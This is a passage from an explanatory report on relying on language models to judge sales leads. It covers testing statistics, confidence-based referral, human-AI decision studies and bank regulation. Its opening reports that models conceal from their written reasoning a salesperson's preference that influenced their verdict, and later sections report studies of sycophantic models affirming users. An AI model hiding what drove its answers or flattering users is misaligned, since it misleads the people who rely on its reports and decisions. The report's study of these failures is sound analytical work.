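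All 15 models disclosed this less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw messages than when a summary stated it. The drop with a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably increase disclosure. A salesperson's hopes for a deal often reach a model through emails and notes in the CRM records, where these models disclosed least. Gema and colleagues didn't test whether the preference caused each answer, so some answers may have matched it anyway.

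Some researchers think that such tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint that influenced it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. In that case, the written steps could still have led to the answer, but a sales manager reading them would not learn that the salesperson's enthusiasm had changed it.

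The reasons are still worth reading for the factual claims in them. If a model writes that an order will take three days to install, someone can check that against the installation policy. But to find out what influenced the verdict, the company has to change one detail and ask the model again.

### Reasons that anyone can run

A model can instead write the decision rules as program code. The code then makes each decision, so nobody has to trust the model's account of its reasoning. Mahesh and colleagues did this with 4,500 founder profiles from VCBench. Their model proposed new rules based on past outcomes, whereas Balakavi's code applied a policy the company already had.

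The researchers showed GPT-5.2 the layout of the profiles, eight example rules, and 120 founders, half of whom had succeeded. The model then wrote 30 rules as Python code. One checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has previously sold a company or taken one public. A program applied every rule to all 4,500 founders without calling the model again, so the same profile always gets the same result.

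Mahesh and colleagues kept a rule only if the founders it matched succeeded more often than average, the difference was statistically significant, and it matched between 1% and 50% of founders. In the first round, 19 of the 30 rules were statistically significant. A simple statistical model then weighted the rules and combined them into a prediction. For a second round, the researchers told GPT-5.2 which groups of founders the rules had failed to separate and asked for 30 more.

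| Method | Precision | Recall | *F*0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| Rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |

The first-round rules did about as well as GPT-4o and found somewhat more of the successes. The second round's published *F*0.5 of 25.0% doesn't match its published precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3%, which give 29.8%. If the 25.0% and the precision are correct, recall was about 10.7%, and the extra rules made the overall result worse.

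All of these results probably overstate how well the rules work. The researchers tested the combined model on founders it hadn't trained on, but they had already used all 4,500 founders to decide which rules to keep. Some rules also match very few people. The rule about cybersecurity experience has the highest success rate but matches only about 17 founders, which is below the researchers' own minimum of 1%. Most of the researchers work for Vela Research, and they tested the method on only one dataset.

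Even so, a reader can find these weaknesses, because the rules and the number of founders each one matches are visible. If a rule favoured customers in one city because of a single good year, a sales team could reject it. Running the rule would show exactly which leads it affects, but not whether the pattern will continue. The method also needs information in fixed fields, so a model would still have to extract any facts that came up only in a phone call.

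### Sending the uncertain leads to a person

A company can rank a model's verdicts by confidence, let the model decide the cases where it is most confident, and send the rest to a person. To choose the cut-off, the company takes leads whose correct verdicts it knows and plots the model's error rate against the share of leads the model decides automatically. If the confidence signal is useful, the error rate falls as the company sends more leads to a person.

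The numbers in this table are invented. Two models each judge 1,000 leads and make 160 errors, but they make them at different levels of confidence.

| Leads decided automatically, most confident first | Model A: errors | Model A: error rate | Model B: errors | Model B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 60 | 30% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 100 | 25% |
| 600 | 34 | 5.7% | 120 | 20% |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 136 | 17% |
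| 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 160 | 16% |

Model A is wrong more often when it is unsure. If the company sends the 200 least certain leads to a person who makes no mistakes, that person corrects 80 of the 160 errors. Model B's most confident verdicts include many false approvals of leads with impressive descriptions. If the same person reviewed Model B's 200 least certain leads, they would correct only 24 errors, and the error rate among the automatic decisions would rise from 16% to 17%. Platt scaling wouldn't help if it kept the leads in the same order of confidence, because the person would still review the same ones.

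The choice of measure can hide this failure. *I-CALM* (2026) counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. By that measure, Model B's error rate appears to improve from 16% to 13.6% when the company refers 200 leads. Plotting false approvals and false rejections separately would show which kind of error remains.

In Ding's results, the benefit varied considerably between real models. GPT-4.1 got 52% of science questions wrong. If a person had taken the 23% on which its answers agreed least, it would have got 48% of the rest wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, referring the least consistent 41% would have reduced the error rate from 42% to 28%. Sending the difficult questions to a larger model resulted in 30% to 36% of questions being answered correctly, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything itself.

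If the model gives each lead a chance of buying, the least certain verdicts are those close to the break-even threshold, which may be far from 50%. If pursuing a lead costs $1,500 and a sale brings in $20,000, the threshold is 7.5%. Pursuing a lead with a 50% chance of buying is then worth $8,500 on average, after costs. Pursuing one with an 8% chance is worth only $100, so the 8% lead is the one to refer to a person, because a small error in the estimate could reverse the verdict.

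The company should also have someone check a random sample of the confident approvals, since under this scheme nobody else would look at them. If 30% of Model B's 200 most confident verdicts are wrong, checking ten of them would find at least one error about 97% of the time.

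## Do people make better business decisions with a model's advice?

The plan to refer uncertain leads to a person assumed that the reviewer would make no mistakes. Reviewers sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice, so even an accurate model may not improve a company's decisions. A flattering model can also improve them if its output includes something the reviewer had overlooked.

### When the person and the model disagree

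Advice changes a yes-or-no decision only when it differs from what the person would have decided alone. Its effect is therefore:

change in correct decisions = (cases where only the model is right × share where the person gives way) − (cases where only the person is right × share where the person gives way)

Suppose a sales representative judges 70 of 100 leads correctly and a model judges 80 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the model alone is right on 24 leads and the representative alone on 14.

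| How the representative responds to disagreement | Gives way when the model is right | Gives way when the model is wrong | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Accepts mostly welcome advice | 25% | 50% | 69 |
| Gives way half the time | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Nearly always gives way | 80% | 80% | 78 |
| Checks the model's reasons | 75% | 25% | 84.5 |

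In the second row, the representative likes to pursue leads. The representative resists the model's useful corrections, which are mostly rejections, and accepts its mistakes, which are mostly approvals. As a result, the decisions get slightly worse even though the model is more accurate than the representative. The representative and the model together make better decisions than the model alone only in the last row, because there the representative can often tell when the model is wrong.

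People can also learn from an adviser they know to be biased. In the earlier example, 6.3% of the leads that the lenient model approved would buy, barely above the base rate of 5%, compared with only 1.7% of the 290 it rejected. A representative who knows that the model approves most leads should give little weight to its approvals and a lot to its rejections.

### Two experiments on flattering advice

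Two large 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether sycophantic advice does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, mainly about conflicts with other people, and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero for some of the messages. Those messages were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had decided against the writer. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of them. On 3,027 more general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models exceeded that by 48%.

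Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated both kinds of model as equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

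In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, most with money at stake. The tasks included forecasting a company's earnings, investing in a fund, and deciding how much to produce when demand is uncertain. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, they then received at random either no advice, a chat with a typical model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or a chat with the same model given an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chats lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message told the model which way the participant was leaning.

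The typical model gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their leanings. The researchers measured the shift by the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned towards a high answer and those who had leaned towards a low one. They expressed the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| | No advice | Typical model | More sycophantic model |
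|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The typical model narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version barely narrowed it. Moving away from a first impression isn't always an improvement, since the impression may be right. But on the seven tasks the researchers classed as objective, the typical model also reduced errors slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

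Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 of them, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic model would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Only six predicted both that the model would pull people back and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the model's opposing arguments had more influence because people were more likely to have overlooked them. Someone who already wants to invest has probably thought of the reasons for investing, so one good reason against it may matter more than three extra reasons in favour. People may also have discounted the praise, as buyers do with an advertisement.

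### Compared with what?

The two studies are easier to reconcile once their comparison groups are clear. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them, and had no group without advice. A one-point difference could mean that endorsement raised people's opinion of themselves, that disapproval lowered it, or both. The researchers say they had no neutral baseline partly because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

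Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who talked to the more sycophantic model ended up about where they would have been without advice. Their choices were 0.18 standard deviations further apart than those of people who used the typical model, because they missed the benefit of a better adviser. If the study had also left out the people who received no advice, it would have shown only this difference between the models, and Conlon and Schwardmann might have concluded that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme.

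The harm from a flattering model therefore depends on what it replaces. A representative who would otherwise decide alone may lose little by consulting one, but the decision could get worse if the model replaces a colleague who would have objected.

The 0.22 figure is less reliable for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to pursue a lead. Suppose nearly everyone who leans towards yes would choose yes. If a chat merely makes some of them choose at random, more of them will choose no, and the gap will shrink even though nobody has learned anything. Three of the 30 tasks were yes-or-no choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13, which was still clearly different from zero. Random choices also wouldn't explain why people's errors shrank.

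People without advice also went straight to their final choice, so those who chatted had about three more minutes to think. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, because the more sycophantic chats had much less effect. But no group spent three minutes thinking alone, so we can't tell how much the time contributed.

To check that their typical model was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About 65% were less sycophantic than the typical model in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had not clearly risen since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, which the models were told to keep to about two sentences, so a sales tool with its own instructions could behave differently.

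The studies also differ on whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to that adviser. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more sycophantic model 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. Both results could be true if people prefer endorsement to disapproval but don't want more praise than current models give. Either way, a vendor's report that salespeople like its model doesn't show that the model improves decisions.

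### A chatbot or a colleague

Many sales teams discuss their deals in a regular meeting, where colleagues can question a hopeful forecast. Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, compared this kind of discussion with advice from a chatbot. They showed nearly 300 executives and managers the recent share prices of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers, before everyone made a second forecast. According to Dataconomy (2025), the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, had the peers talk in small groups, and told the ChatGPT users not to talk to anyone.

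The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. The peer groups became more cautious and more accurate. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one recorded people's forecasts before the advice, so it shows both that the ChatGPT users became less accurate and that they did worse than the peer groups.

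But everyone was forecasting the price of the same share, Nvidia's, over a single month. Higher forecasts were less accurate, but if the price had jumped, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. The groups also differed in more than their use of AI, since the ChatGPT users worked alone and the others talked with people who had made their own forecasts. Averaging several people's opinions often improves a forecast, so four executives who each consulted ChatGPT and then discussed their forecasts might have done as well as the peer groups.

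The increase in confidence may matter more to a sales manager than the error in the price. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the typical model made people more accurate and, reasonably, more certain. The more sycophantic version increased their certainty further but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. A manager who trusts the most certain-sounding representative could therefore favour the one using the most sycophantic chatbot.

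### The same advice, different results

The best evidence on business results comes from a trial of an AI adviser for small firms in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues randomly gave some entrepreneurs access to an assistant based on GPT-4 and tracked their revenues and profits. They followed 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes from May to November 2023, according to their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Half could ask the assistant any business question on WhatsApp. The others received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School.

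On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But among owners whose businesses were in the weaker half before the trial, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among the stronger half, revenues and profits were about 15% higher with the assistant. The journal article says only that high performers "may have benefited", but it states with more confidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently.

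Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, which usually mixed generic suggestions with specific ones. The weaker owners more often followed the generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

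This matches the first table, where the result depends on which advice people accept. However, the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not which suggestions the owners followed. The weaker owners may have cut prices because they were already short of customers, and may also have had less money to try anything else. The evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence about why.

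If a company tests a model on its sales team and looks only at average sales, it could miss that the model helps some representatives and harms others. If the model raised the sales of the ten best representatives and lowered those of the ten weakest by the same amount, average sales would not change, even though the company could do better by giving the model only to the ten best. To detect such differences, the company should group representatives by their past results before the trial begins, because afterwards it could always find some group that happened to do well.

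The trial is less informative about approving leads, because the owners asked for ideas on running a business and bore the losses from bad ideas themselves. It also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model that can see a company's accounts may give fewer generic suggestions.

### Strategic decisions

A bid for a large contract, or the purchase of another company, is more like a strategic decision than a routine sales enquiry because it happens rarely, involves many uncertain factors and takes a long time to succeed or fail.

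Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, studied 348 people making a strategic decision with limited time. Those who used a language model took a broader but shallower view of the problem and felt more overloaded with information. Their foresight was no better. A manager preparing a bid might similarly get a list of 15 risks from a model and never work out that two of them, a late delivery and a penalty clause, would together wipe out the profit. People with more time might make better use of the longer list, so the result applies best to hurried decisions.

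*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 976 managers. One group used GPT-4o, another had no AI, and the third used Aristotle, a system the researchers built from several AI agents to help managers reason about why a strategy should work. An AEA RCT Registry entry that appears to be for this trial describes the task as a decision about acquiring a company.

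The effect of AI depended on who used it. More experienced managers produced better strategies without becoming more confident. Highly educated managers became overconfident and relied on the AI too readily, particularly when the system was designed to reason the way they had learned to. Agreement with such a system may feel like independent support when it mostly reflects a shared method. Similarly, a salesperson who applies BANT could be falsely reassured by a model that applies it in the same way.

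The trial can't show whether experience itself protects people, because the researchers couldn't assign experience to managers, and those with long careers may differ from others in many ways. Nobody carried the strategies out, so the researchers judged them by ratings, including experts' ratings. As with the startup rankings discussed earlier, a strategy that experts rate highly may still fail.

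In both the Kenyan trial and this one, the people who gained were those who already had some business skill. These results contradict the common hope that AI will help the weakest staff most. There is more evidence for that hope in narrow tasks such as drafting emails, where a person can use the model's output almost unchanged.

### Why adding a person may not improve on the model

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on how people and AI perform together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

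In the first table, for example, the representative who gives way half the time gets 75 decisions right, better than the representative's own 70 but worse than the model's 80. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task also recognise bad advice about it.

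Most of those experiments predate current language models, but the Kickstarter tournament gave a similar result. The best model's ranking of the projects was better on its own than when Csaszar and colleagues averaged it with the best investor's.

Fluent advice may make its mistakes harder to notice. State of AI's *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* summarises a Wharton business school experiment with 1,372 people, who followed wrong AI advice about 80% of the time. Their confidence rose even though the researchers had deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong.

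Following wrong advice 80% of the time is alarming only in comparison with how often people follow correct advice. If the representative in the first table follows 80% of all the model's advice, right or wrong, they make 78 correct decisions, compared with 70 when working alone. But they improve only because the model is more accurate than they are. If it were right about only 50 of the 100 leads, the same habit would reduce their correct decisions to 54. Heavy reliance will therefore look much worse in an experiment where half the advice is deliberately wrong than it would with a model that is right 95% of the time.

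If a model is consistently better than the staff at one kind of decision, asking them to approve each of its decisions could make the results worse. A sales representative may still be better at other decisions, such as whether a contact has authority to buy, because the representative has met the customer and the model has only a transcript. It would make sense for the model to check orders against the price list and for the representative to judge what the customer meant.

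### A salesperson who needs a full pipeline

Sales managers often judge representatives partly by their pipeline, the list of deals each representative is working on. This gives representatives a reason to approve leads even when they are unlikely to buy. None of these studies tested advice on people with this incentive.

Suppose a company pays a representative $100 for each lead that enters the pipeline and a commission of $1,000 for each sale. At the earlier figures of $1,500 per pursuit and $20,000 per sale, a lead with a 2% chance of buying loses the company $1,100 on average but earns the representative $120, ignoring the value of their time. Even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't make this representative drop the lead, though they could use a favourable one to persuade the manager.

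Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the most encouraging, but it applies best to a sales representative who wants to know the right answer. Their participants earned a bonus for being right on the objective tasks, which gave them a reason to listen to opposing arguments. A representative with a pipeline target is instead motivated to ignore those arguments and repeat the supporting ones. Conlon and Schwardmann also expect that sycophancy could do more harm when a question involves people's identity or ego.

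Cheng and colleagues' participants had that kind of stake because they were discussing their own behaviour. A sales representative who has spent a month on a deal may likewise want to hear that the month wasn't wasted. But admitting fault to a friend is very different from dropping a customer, and the experiment measured attitudes and intentions rather than business decisions. Its results make the risk plausible but don't show how large it would be in sales.

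The Nvidia experiment is relevant to a manager who is considering replacing deal meetings with a chatbot, though its executives were not trying to fill a sales pipeline. The Kenyan trial suggests that weaker sales representatives might follow generic advice, such as offering a discount to save a deal. The problem could be worse in sales because a representative who gives a discount spends mostly the company's money, whereas the owners in Kenya paid for their own price cuts.

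A company can measure this on its own team with a small change to Conlon and Schwardmann's design. Each representative records whether to pursue a lead before seeing the model's recommendation, and again afterwards. For a random share of leads, the model gives no recommendation. Where the price list and installation policy determine whether a lead is worth pursuing, the company can count how often representatives change their decision to match the model's correct rejections, and how often to match its wrong approvals. If they accept most of the wrong approvals and few of the correct rejections, a more accurate model will help less than sending its rejections directly to the manager who pays for the pursuit.

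## How much evidence is enough to rely on the model?

A company that uses a model to suggest questions for a sales call needs much less evidence than one that lets the model reject leads. A salesperson can ignore a silly question, but nobody will notice that the model rejected a good lead if no person reviews it. Before collecting evidence, the company should write down what the model will do and what has to be true for that to be safe.

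### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | Claim that must hold | Test that would support it | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions for a salesperson | The questions raise points the salesperson would have missed | Salespeople try the drafts on a few dozen calls, and someone checks the drafts against the records | Salespeople discard most of the questions, or the drafts contain invented facts |
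| Ranking leads for people to review | The top of the list holds more buyers than the staff's own list or a simple rule's | The model ranks live leads without anyone seeing the list, and the company later counts the buyers near the top | The simple rule finds as many buyers |
| Rejecting leads unseen | So few of the rejected leads would buy that pursuing them would lose money | Staff pursue a random sample of the leads the model would reject | The purchase rate could plausibly be above break-even |
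| Committing money | The model rarely approves opportunities that break the rules, and its forecasts are well calibrated | The model judges new disqualifying cases, and the company compares its forecasts with later outcomes | The model makes more false approvals than the company had decided to allow |

Gathering enough evidence to let the model reject leads without staff review is expensive. If staff pursue 39 random leads that the model would reject and none of them buys, the company can be 95% confident that the purchase rate among such leads is below the earlier break-even rate of 7.5%. At $1,500 per lead, that costs $58,500. If one lead buys, the company needs a sample of 62 with no other sales to reach the same conclusion. The profitable model in the earlier example rejects 575 leads, of whom 5 would buy, so a random sample of 39 would contain no buyers only about 70% of the time.

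### Fifty-nine disqualifying cases

Before a model commits money, the company needs to know how often it approves opportunities that the rules disqualify. Suppose the company collects 59 disqualifying cases and the model rejects them all. If the model's true false-approval rate were 5%, it would reject each case with probability 0.95, and all 59 with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If a company checks 59 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the probability of 59 clean cases would be 4.8%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. With 58 cases, the probability would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence. For other limits, the number of clean cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 1% requires about 300.

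A test that allows no mistakes will fail many good models. A company that can find more cases to test can allow a mistake or two and still be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 5%.

| False approvals allowed | Disqualifying cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

Someone has to find these cases by reviewing ordinary leads, and the work depends on how common disqualifying leads are.

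| Share of leads that are disqualifying | Leads to review to find 59, on average |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74 |
| 50% | 118 |
| 12% | 492 |
| 5% | 1,180 |
| 1% | 5,900 |

A company should plan for about a fifth more than these averages in case it is unlucky. In Balakavi's simulated records, 80% of leads failed at least one BANT factor, but only 12% failed on timeline, so testing the rules as a whole would take far fewer leads than testing the timeline rule alone. If only five of the 59 cases are authority failures, a clean result shows only that the false-approval rate for authority is below 45%. The company can plant rare faults in otherwise good leads, but the result then applies only to planted faults, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

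Whether a 5% miss rate is low enough depends on how much the misses cost. If a company sees 100 bids a year that it should disqualify, and each costs $8,000 to prepare, missing 5% of them wastes $40,000. If the model can sign fixed-price contracts, five bad ones might bankrupt the company.

### What a confidence interval covers

GPT-4o accepted 29 of the 31 deals (94%) that a salesperson had wrongly vouched for. Balakavi gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98%. If he repeated the experiment many times with new calls of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4o accepts most such deals, but the true rate could easily be 80% or 97%. Kimi K2.6 accepted 27 of the 31, with an interval of 71% to 95%, so we can't tell from this experiment which model is more easily misled.

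The interval allows only for luck in which calls came up. It doesn't allow for the possibility that real calls differ from simulated ones.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide to testing language models. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval is larger for the wider population because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. In NIST's own data, some pairs of models differed clearly on the test questions but not on the wider population. A company needs the larger interval because it wants to know how the model will perform on future leads. Running the same 59 leads ten times gives a better estimate of how the model handles those leads, but it doesn't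 provide as much evidence about future leads as testing 590 different ones.

### Long runs without a mistake

Even a low error rate leads to mistakes if the model makes enough decisions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the model succeeds on each task with probability *θ*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *θⁿ*. A model that correctly rejects 99% of unqualified leads has only a 37% chance of rejecting 100 in a row.

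In practice, nobody knows *θ*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues begin with assumptions about its likely values and update them with test results. In the simplest version, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the test. After 59 clean cases, the formula becomes:

chance of *n* more clean cases = 60 ÷ (60 + *n*)

The estimated chance that the model makes no mistake is 98% for the next disqualifying lead, 86% for the next 10, and 37.5% for the next 100. Raising the chance for 100 leads to 90% would take 899 test cases without a mistake.

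The result also depends on the starting assumptions. If the company starts by treating low success rates as more likely, with an average of one in three, the same 59 clean cases give only a 14% chance that the next 100 will all be clean. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore calculate a range of answers from a range of starting assumptions.

Their method also weights each kind of task by how often it occurs in use. Suppose a model approves 2% of unqualified leads from the company's website and 10% of those from trade fairs. If 80% of unqualified leads come from the website, the overall false-approval rate is 3.6%. If the company shifts its marketing so that 80% come from trade fairs, the rate rises to 8.4%, even though the model is the same.

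The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the model starts each task in a fresh session. That is reasonable for software that sends leads to the model one at a time, but not for an agent that carries its memory from one customer to the next. Even separate sessions can fail together, since one wrong entry in the price list could cause 50 false approvals in a morning.

### Testing before anyone acts on the verdicts

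The company should decide on the pass mark, the number of cases and the number of runs before it sees any results. When Balakavi had models decide budget and timeline themselves, GPT-5 got 64 of the 100 leads right in one run and 58 in another, while o3-mini got 62 and then 71. With a pass mark of 60, a team that chose which run to count after seeing the results could either pass or fail GPT-5. Balakavi's report that his prediction about quote rules failed is more credible because he recorded the prediction in advance.

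The people who write the prompts shouldn't see the final test cases. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, all of which lead the model to approve 5% of disqualifying leads, and tests each prompt on 59 new disqualifying leads. There is about a 63% chance that at least one prompt produces no wrong approvals, although none is better than the others. If the team can also see the cases, it can write instructions that fit them. The company should therefore keep a set of cases hidden and use it once, on the final prompt. A testing programme that NIST launched in July 2026 also uses hidden datasets, so that developers can't train their models on the test data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

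The next step is a silent trial, in which the model assesses live leads while staff work as usual without seeing its verdicts, so its errors can't affect their decisions. The trial also exposes problems that a prepared test can miss, such as incomplete records or call transcripts that arrive the day after someone has to decide. It can take months, however. If a team receives 20 leads a week and 12% should be disqualified, it will need about 25 weeks to see 59 of those. A silent trial also can't show how salespeople will respond to the model's advice, so the company still needs a controlled trial afterwards.

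### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, company records and customers. Suppose the simulated customer has $4,000 to spend on four units of a product, and the price rises from $599.99 to $1,049.99 each. The four units now cost $4,199.96, so the lead no longer qualifies. The company has to correct its answer key before testing the model again, or it will mark the right verdict wrong.

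A vendor can also replace the model without the company noticing. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses this problem in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it issued to its examiners in November. The law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with new prompts, model updates or a vendor's modifications.

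Rerunning a small hidden test every month would catch large changes. If the false-approval rate has risen to 10%, a test with 29 disqualifying leads has a 95% chance of producing at least one false approval. But a model with a true rate of 1% would also produce at least one about a quarter of the time, so a single false approval is a reason to test more leads before switching the model off.

### What regulators ask for

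Banks have had formal guidance on checking statistical models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 version. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. In a sales department, the need for independence rules out a reviewer whose bonus depends on the size of the pipeline. The guidance also recommends normally validating a model before its first use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened.

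However, a footnote excludes AI agents and generative AI, which includes language models. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules. If a bank used Balakavi's extract-then-compute method, the guidance would cover neither the model that reads the call nor the code that applies the policy. The Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves, and the guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers.

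The OCC's framework covers generative AI and agents but creates no new requirements. It describes four levels of risk, based on factors such as how serious and reversible a decision is and how independently the system acts. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example that a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, an old model that rejects leads without human review needs stronger evidence than a new one that suggests questions for a call. Steptoe adds that naming a human reviewer may not be enough, because the reviewer needs the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

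NIST has also drafted voluntary advice on automated tests of language models, partly for companies that deploy them. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, outlines three stages: choosing a goal and a suitable test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't answer every question about a system. For example, an automated test can show whether a model applies the installation policy, but not whether using the model increases sales.

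Few of the legal duties in the EU's AI Act apply to qualifying business leads. Under Annex III, a system is high-risk if it is meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect fraud. This doesn't cover a model that predicts whether a hospital will buy software, because the hospital isn't a natural person and the model doesn't rate its credit. It probably does cover a model that decides whether a private customer can be trusted to pay in instalments, and may cover one that does the same for a sole trader. The annex also covers systems that evaluate workers' performance, which could include a tool that scores sales representatives on how they handle leads. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

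### Reading a vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor advertises that its model catches 95% of unqualified leads. If it caught 19 out of 20, the confidence interval is 76% to 99%, but if it caught 190 out of 200, the interval narrows to 91% to 97%. Neither result shows how many good leads the model rejected, so a buyer should ask for both error rates and the number of cases behind each.

The buyer should also ask who chose the cases, who judged the answers, and what the vendor compared the model with. A vendor that picks its own cases can leave out the difficult ones, even without meaning to. Judges may reward a well-written explanation instead of a correct verdict. Almost any model looks good next to a weak alternative. All three questions apply to Microsoft's comparison of its sales agent with ChatGPT. A sales manager would learn more from a comparison with the company's own representatives or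 with a simple rule.

Vendors may refuse to reveal how their models work, but the Federal Reserve still recommends that banks validate the models they buy and compare their outputs with outcomes. A sales team can do the same by running the vendor's model on the team's own hidden cases. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that vendors may change the underlying model without changing the contract, and suggests contract terms that cover notice of important changes and the right to audit. Without such notice, a company may not know that its test results are out of date.

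### When testing costs more than it saves

Gathering this much evidence costs too much for small decisions. It wouldn't make sense to spend $58,500 to find out whether a model can safely reject a handful of leads. Regulators partly accept this. The Federal Reserve says a bank may only need to keep a list of the models that matter little and watch for changes. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC has also confirmed that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

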